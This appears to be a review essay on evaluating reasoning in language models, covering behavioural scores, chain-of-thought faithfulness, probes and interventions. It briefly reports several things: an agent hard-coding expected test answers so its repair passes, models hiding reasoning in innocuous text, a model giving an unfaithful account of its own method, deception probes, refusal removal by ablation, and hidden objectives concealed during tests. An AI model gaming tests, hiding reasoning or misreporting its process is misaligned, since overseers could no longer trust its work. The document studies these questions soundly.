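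The shared pattern supports the claim that many of the same problems are demanding for both people and models. It is also weak evidence against pure recall, because looking up a stored answer should take no longer for a hard problem, although a model could have stored long solutions too. It does not show that people and models take the same steps. According to Hu and Wang, the critic Marin Dujmović illustrated this by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but they move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accept that their result concerns how much effort a problem requires, not how it is solved.

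### When the written steps have to carry the computation

Defenders of step-by-step scoring have a stronger argument for long problems. If a problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass can complete, and the model has not memorised the answer or found a shortcut, it has to use the text to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, so the chain of thought can't be just an explanation written after the answer was reached. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should score the steps for both validity and faithfulness, and treat imperfect faithfulness as something to measure and improve.

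The argument for trusting written reasoning applies only where the model needs the text to reach its answer. Testers can check this by having the model answer without writing out any reasoning first. Vankov and colleagues' result suggests that GPT-OSS-120B did not need written reasoning on five of their six tasks, so the argument gives no reason to trust what it wrote on those five. Even on a long problem, the model may do several steps within each forward pass and write down only some of them.

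The argument also establishes only that the tokens carry information, not that they mean what a reader would take them to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning steps in text that appears to be about something else. *Confidence-aware pseudo-label selection and verifier training for semi-supervised LLM reasoning* reviews evidence of a milder form of this gap, in which worked examples with invalid steps can help a model almost as much as valid ones, and the relevance and order of the steps sometimes matter more than their correctness.

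For some problems, a precise edit can test whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. Suppose a model adds twenty ten-digit numbers column by column and writes down each carry. A tester reduces the carry into the thousands column by one and lets the model continue. If the model uses the written carry in its addition, its total should be exactly 1,000 too low. A model that ignored the text would give the correct total, and a model confused by the change would be unlikely to make that particular error. If many such edits have the predicted effects, the model is using the written carries to calculate its answer, at least for these steps.

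Scoring the steps is useful even without this evidence. It catches answers that are right by luck, and a computer can check arithmetic or a formal proof line by line. Twenty valid steps on a new problem are also much harder to produce by chance than one correct multiple-choice answer. But such a score is still a behavioural test, though a more demanding one. It measures whether the model can write valid reasoning and doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Developers can also train models to write steps that a grader likes, just as they can train them to give the right answers.

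Testing a model's written reasoning by making a precise edit to it is hardest where scores most need support. When a carry in a sum is changed, the effect on the answer is easy to work out. But if a model lists five reasons for judging a news site unreliable and a tester deletes one, nobody can say how far the verdict should move.

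## What evidence from inside a model adds

When a model lists five reasons for distrusting a news site, its text does not show how much each reason contributed to the verdict. Interpretability researchers with full access to the model can instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. They can record these numbers, or change some of them and let the model continue its computation.

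### Three levels of evidence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence about a model's abilities. It illustrates the levels with a story that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Maxi's chocolate is in a blue cupboard, and while he is away, someone moves it to a green one. The test question is where Maxi will look for it.

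At the behavioural level, a tester asks the question and marks the answer. "The blue cupboard" is correct, but the story may have been in the model's training data. At the representational level, researchers examine what information the model's activations contain. If they can read off where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is, the model represents the distinction the test depends on, though it might not use that information. At the mechanistic level, researchers change the encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one. If the model then answers "the green cupboard", the encoded belief probably helped produce the answer.

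Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest of the three, but also the scarcest. Researchers need access to a model's parameters to gather it, so most study small models and narrow tasks. Companies can study their own leading models, but outsiders have trouble repeating the work.

Causal evidence does not always require access to a model's internals. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) also accept evidence from controlled changes to a prompt or to training, if those changes rule out other explanations. By that standard, a perturbation test already gives causal evidence about which features of a problem an answer depends on. A process definition of reasoning is about the steps between the problem and the answer, and changing the model's activations gives causal evidence about those steps.

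### Reading a game board and editing it

A small network trained on the board game Othello shows how researchers get each kind of evidence. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares. Li and colleagues trained the network only on sequences of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, but its predictions alone could not show whether it was keeping track of the board or had picked up patterns in which moves tend to follow which.

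A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. To build one for a single square of the board, researchers do the following:

1. They run the network on many games and record its activations after each move.
2. They replay the games to find out what was on the square each time.
3. They train the classifier to predict this from the activations alone.
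4. They test it on games that it has not seen.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Suppose there are only three activations, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, and the probe has learned the weights 1, 0 and −1. Then z is 0.9 + 0.4, or 1.3. A positive total could mean that the disc on the square belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a negative total that it belongs to the opponent. (A real probe uses far more activations, and also has to recognise empty squares.)

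Li and colleagues recovered the whole board with nonlinear probes. But a nonlinear probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, even if the network had not. Nanda and colleagues removed this doubt by recovering the board with linear probes, though they had to label the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

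An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal activity, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. In this case, the researchers do the following:

1. They pause the network at one of its middle layers.
2. They change the activations until the probe's reading for one square switches from "mine" to "yours".
3. They let the remaining layers run.
4. They compare the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the edited board.

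In the invented example, changing the activations to −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 changes the total from 1.3 to −1.3. The second activation stays the same because its weight is zero. When the researchers edited the real network in this way, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, not the actual one. The network therefore had a record of the board and used it to predict moves. This is evidence of an internal model but not of search, because a network can keep track of a board without working out good moves.

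### Two ways to add on a clock face

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small networks could do the same sum equally well using different algorithms. The networks had learned to add numbers as people add hours on a clock, where 11 + 3 makes 2, but with more than 12 numbers. Inside the networks, the numbers lay around a circle, with each number a at an angle θ_a.

Some networks added the angles. On an ordinary clock, 11 is at 330° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 420°, or one full turn and 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To find the horizontal and vertical position of the answer, the network has to multiply the positions of the two numbers, as in the formula

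cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm. Other networks used what they called the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and doubling 1 gives 2. In general, the midpoint is at

cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2)).

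The part in the second bracket gives a direction halfway between the two angles, and the factor in front sets the distance from the centre. That distance is greatest when the two numbers are the same and zero when they are opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, so it has no direction. The networks compensated for this by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle were closer together on another.

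Small differences in a network's design or random starting values could affect which algorithm it learned, and some networks used several at once. Testers could not tell the algorithms apart by accuracy, but they could with a finer behavioural measure, because a Pizza network favours the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are nearly opposite. However, they would hardly have thought to check for that pattern before someone had looked inside a network and found the algorithm.

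### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, a network that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features contributed to the answer and found a path from Dallas to Texas, which combined with the idea of a capital to lead to Austin. They also found a shortcut active at the same time.

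The replacement model is only an approximation, so they also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, which they had found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, Claude answered "Sacramento".

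A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, which a benchmark could not have shown by marking "Austin" correct. On the causal account of validity, such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of two-step inference. The experiment also shows that inference and a shortcut can both contribute to a single answer, so it may be a mistake to ask which one produced it. Under Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition, these two steps would probably not count as reasoning, since nothing suggests that the model searched for them.

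A second case bears on Karl Lashley's objection that a sequence of words does not reveal whether the speaker planned the later ones. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing these features at that point changed how likely Claude was to end the line with a particular word, while the same change at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the planning.

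### An addition that the model explains wrongly

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. Asked how it did so, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model instead used two groups of features. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked from the last digits alone, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

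Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately. The answer and the explanation are both arithmetically correct, so grading either one would not have revealed that the explanation doesn't describe how the model added.

The model neither follows the method in Levesque's small book of instructions for adding nor looks up complete sums in a table. The internal evidence also shows that it uses part of its method outside explicit sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in other texts where such an addition would make the next number end in 5, including a table of astronomical measurements. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers swapped this feature for the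 one that adds numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. An arithmetic benchmark could show that a model gets both sums and dates right, but not that it uses the same component for both.

The same study includes a case closer to judgement. The model was given the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, severe pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision, which fits preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented as a possible diagnosis. In another case, the model suggested asking a tired and breathless man about chest pain, but the researchers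 could not tell whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another. So the method can show that a particular diagnosis affected the answer, but not always that the model weighed the evidence well.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

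### Tests on larger models in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method to test a larger number of inferences in stronger Anthropic models. They looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. To find it, they measured how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts:

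J_ℓ = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in layer ℓ).

J_ℓ is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that converts activity at layer ℓ into its average effect on the output. Applying it to the activations gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. The averaging helps separate a general tendency to mention spiders, for example, from how that idea is used in a particular prompt.

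Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is on the list at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

They then repeated this on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate fact. In another experiment, they replaced a country, month, animal or number in 16 kinds of question. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

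| What the researchers replaced | How often the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The unspoken step in two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| A country, month, animal or number | 76 of 192 trials (40%) |
| The same, using a change twice as strong | 101 of 192 trials (53%) |

The swap might supply the answer instead of the step that leads to it, because the activity for "ant" could already contain a trace of the number 6. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. That worked only at later layers, so the model evidently used the animal before it had computed the number of legs.

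In a longer calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49, without writing out any steps. Inside the model, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. Interventions confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model can complete a short chain of steps within a single forward pass.

These percentages don't measure how much of the models' behaviour the method explains, because Gurnee and colleagues chose short questions with a known intermediate step, and their main method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. If a swap fails, the model may have used a shortcut, or the researchers may have changed the wrong activity. The result is better read as showing that the intermediate step mattered on at least 70% of these 50 questions. The internal activity that the method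 describes accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the models could still speak fluently and do many routine tasks, but they struggled with more complex reasoning. The experiments used models from 2025, which are much weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

### Several mechanisms for the same data

A mechanistic explanation can face the same difficulty as one based on scores, because several mechanisms may fit all the observations. Gupta and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that different internal mechanisms can produce identical patterns of inputs and outputs. Interpretability methods can even produce explanations of random networks, which have learned nothing. Such false findings are called "dead salmon", after an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show activity because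 the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction.

For example, suppose a network receives two signals, A and B, and responds when exactly one of them is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check for A without B and for B without A, and respond if it finds either. Both procedures give the right response in all four possible cases. In a network with more parts than it needs, researchers might find one set of parts that seems to follow the first procedure and another that seems to follow the second.

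Larger models leave more room for disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes teams that mapped the features of the same model and got different results. A feature that one team labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

Interventions reduce this problem because two mechanisms that produce the same outputs may respond differently when a researcher changes something inside them. In the two-signal example, suppressing the part that detects A without B would affect only a network that uses such a part. Researchers can also run their method on a random network, and distrust the method if it finds an equally convincing explanation there.

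The objection is also more serious for more detailed claims. Lindsey and colleagues could be wrong about many of the connections in their diagram and still be right that Claude got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. Any rival account has to explain why replacing Texas with California inside the model makes it answer Sacramento. A claim to have mapped all of the model's connections would need much more evidence.

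### Information that a model does not use

A probe can also find information that plays no part in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish. They asked it to name the language, answer a question such as which famous author wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to find inside the model during all four tasks.

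They then replaced the activity for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model named the language as French, and when asked for an author, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages. Someone who had only read the word "Spanish" from the activations could not have known which tasks depended on that activity.

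The method can also miss information that a model uses. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, Claude has to keep track of how many characters it has written. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared among the words the method found. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. So failing to find information is weak evidence that a model lacks it, just as a failed test is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

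Probes also rely on shortcuts. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes from the same research on texts that contained falsehoods but no attempt to deceive, including sarcasm, the beliefs of a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. They had apparently learned what deceptive text tends to look like, much as Greene's pigeons had learned the backgrounds of photographs with people in them.

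The two results are compatible because the test texts were different. They show that a probe needs the same kinds of control as a benchmark. It should be tested on new examples, including some that have the target's surface features but are not instances of it. Even a good probe may not identify what causes the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best pattern of activity for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best one for changing it. A probe could therefore be useful for warning of a behaviour even if an intervention based on it failed.

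### Whether a mechanism counts as reasoning

Even with a correct and complete description of every calculation in a model, researchers would still have to decide which calculations to call reasoning. Friedman and Duede (2026) make the same argument about beliefs, desires and intentions in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

Researchers usually begin by listing the conditions a belief must meet. One list requires a belief to be generally accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different subjects, and guide what the system does. Researchers then look for internal activity that meets these conditions. They might, for instance, train a probe to distinguish a model's activations for true sentences from those for false ones. An early probe trained only on affirmative sentences failed when other researchers added negations, which showed that it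 had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede think there is a further difficulty.

People sometimes act on a statement without believing it, as when an engineer designs a bridge for a heavier load than she expects it to carry. Philosophers call this acceptance. It can guide the engineer's actions and fit with other things she accepts, so it meets many of the conditions for belief. To tell the two apart, an observer has to see what happens when the evidence or the stakes change. For example, the engineer might design for the load she expects if a collapse would do no harm. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make distinctions this fine, and argue that researchers need to observe behaviour in many settings.

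Lindsey and colleagues describe a model's path from Dallas to Austin as genuine two-step reasoning because the answer depends on a chain of intermediate steps. It is less clear whether the model's method for adding 36 and 59, which combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, counts as reasoning. If reasoning means deriving an answer through suitable steps, someone has to judge whether these steps are suitable, and part of the case that they are is that they give correct answers on many different sums. A mechanism with tidy intermediate steps that led to useless conclusions would be a poor candidate for reasoning.

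This argument does not make the internal evidence redundant. It is also compatible with psychologism, which holds that processing matters but allows that behaviour is relevant too. Behaviour can help to establish a concept that later evidence about mechanism corrects, much as thermometers corrected the sense of touch. The Othello network shows how such a correction can begin. The researchers started with the distinction between black and white discs, because that is how people describe the game, and found that the network used a different one.

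### From mechanisms to predictions

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that there are firm limits to what behaviour can show about intelligence, and that AI researchers should stop chasing high scores and uncover the mechanisms behind them.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, share his dissatisfaction with scores but recommend a different remedy. In one of their examples, two AI agents have to repair a faulty program, and both repairs pass all the tests. One agent has written in the expected answers for the cases that were failing. The other has found the general fault and corrected it. Let M be the score, φ the property that a tester cares about, and π_A and π_B the ways in which the two agents behave. Then

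M(π_A) = M(π_B), but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

The score therefore does not identify the property. Cherep and colleagues propose adding a measure that distinguishes the agents, such as one based on each agent's edits. They also recommend changing an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. When they altered prices, ratings and other details on shopping websites, they found AI agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers.

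They accept that the study of mechanisms can support strong causal claims, but they worry that such findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of what a system will do in other settings. The Dallas experiment showed that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step on one question, but a buyer cannot infer from this how often it will make mistakes in a 40-page contract. Testing it on a large set of new contracts would be a better guide, even if nobody knew how the model read them.

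Some mechanisms do lead to general predictions. Gupta and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which researchers found a single pattern of activity that controlled refusals in several models. After they removed it, the models no longer refused harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, a poor estimate should usually make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. A tester could look for such errors in thousands of sums without access to the model's activations.

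Millière's criticism, like Konigsberg's, applies more to tables of scores than to behavioural experiments designed to distinguish between processes. Cherep and colleagues expect behavioural testing and interpretability to help each other. Behavioural tests can find a pattern that needs explaining, and interpretability researchers can then investigate how the model produces it. Interpretability can also guide behavioural tests, as it did with the clock-face networks, where knowing the internal algorithm made it clear which sums to compare.

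How much internal evidence adds also depends on the claim. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent, since a model could conceal it during a test. Many claims about reasoning combine both kinds, such as the claim that a model solved a new problem without using a shortcut. Correct answers are much less direct evidence that it used no shortcut than that it can solve the problem. Internal evidence can help, but a search of the activations may also miss a shortcut, as the experiment on line lengths suggests.

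### How complete an account researchers can expect

Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards more practical uses of interpretability. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into features, do worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and that steering a model through these features is fragile. They consider evidence about mechanisms necessary, but not yet sufficient, for verifying the most serious safety claims.

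Other researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that most individual neurons are understandable after all. In a preliminary check of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Some people at OpenAI welcomed this as a historic advance, while several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz thinks the result is important but does not mean researchers will soon understand whole models. Even if they knew each neuron's main job, they would still have to find out how the neurons combine, much as a reader who knows what each word in a book means must still work out what the words mean together.

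Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Longer outputs are also harder to explain. Each diagram in Lindsey and colleagues' study explains one token of output, such as "Austin". A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. To explain that answer in the same way, a researcher would need to find out which of those tokens mattered, trace how the model produced them, and show how each one affected the rest.
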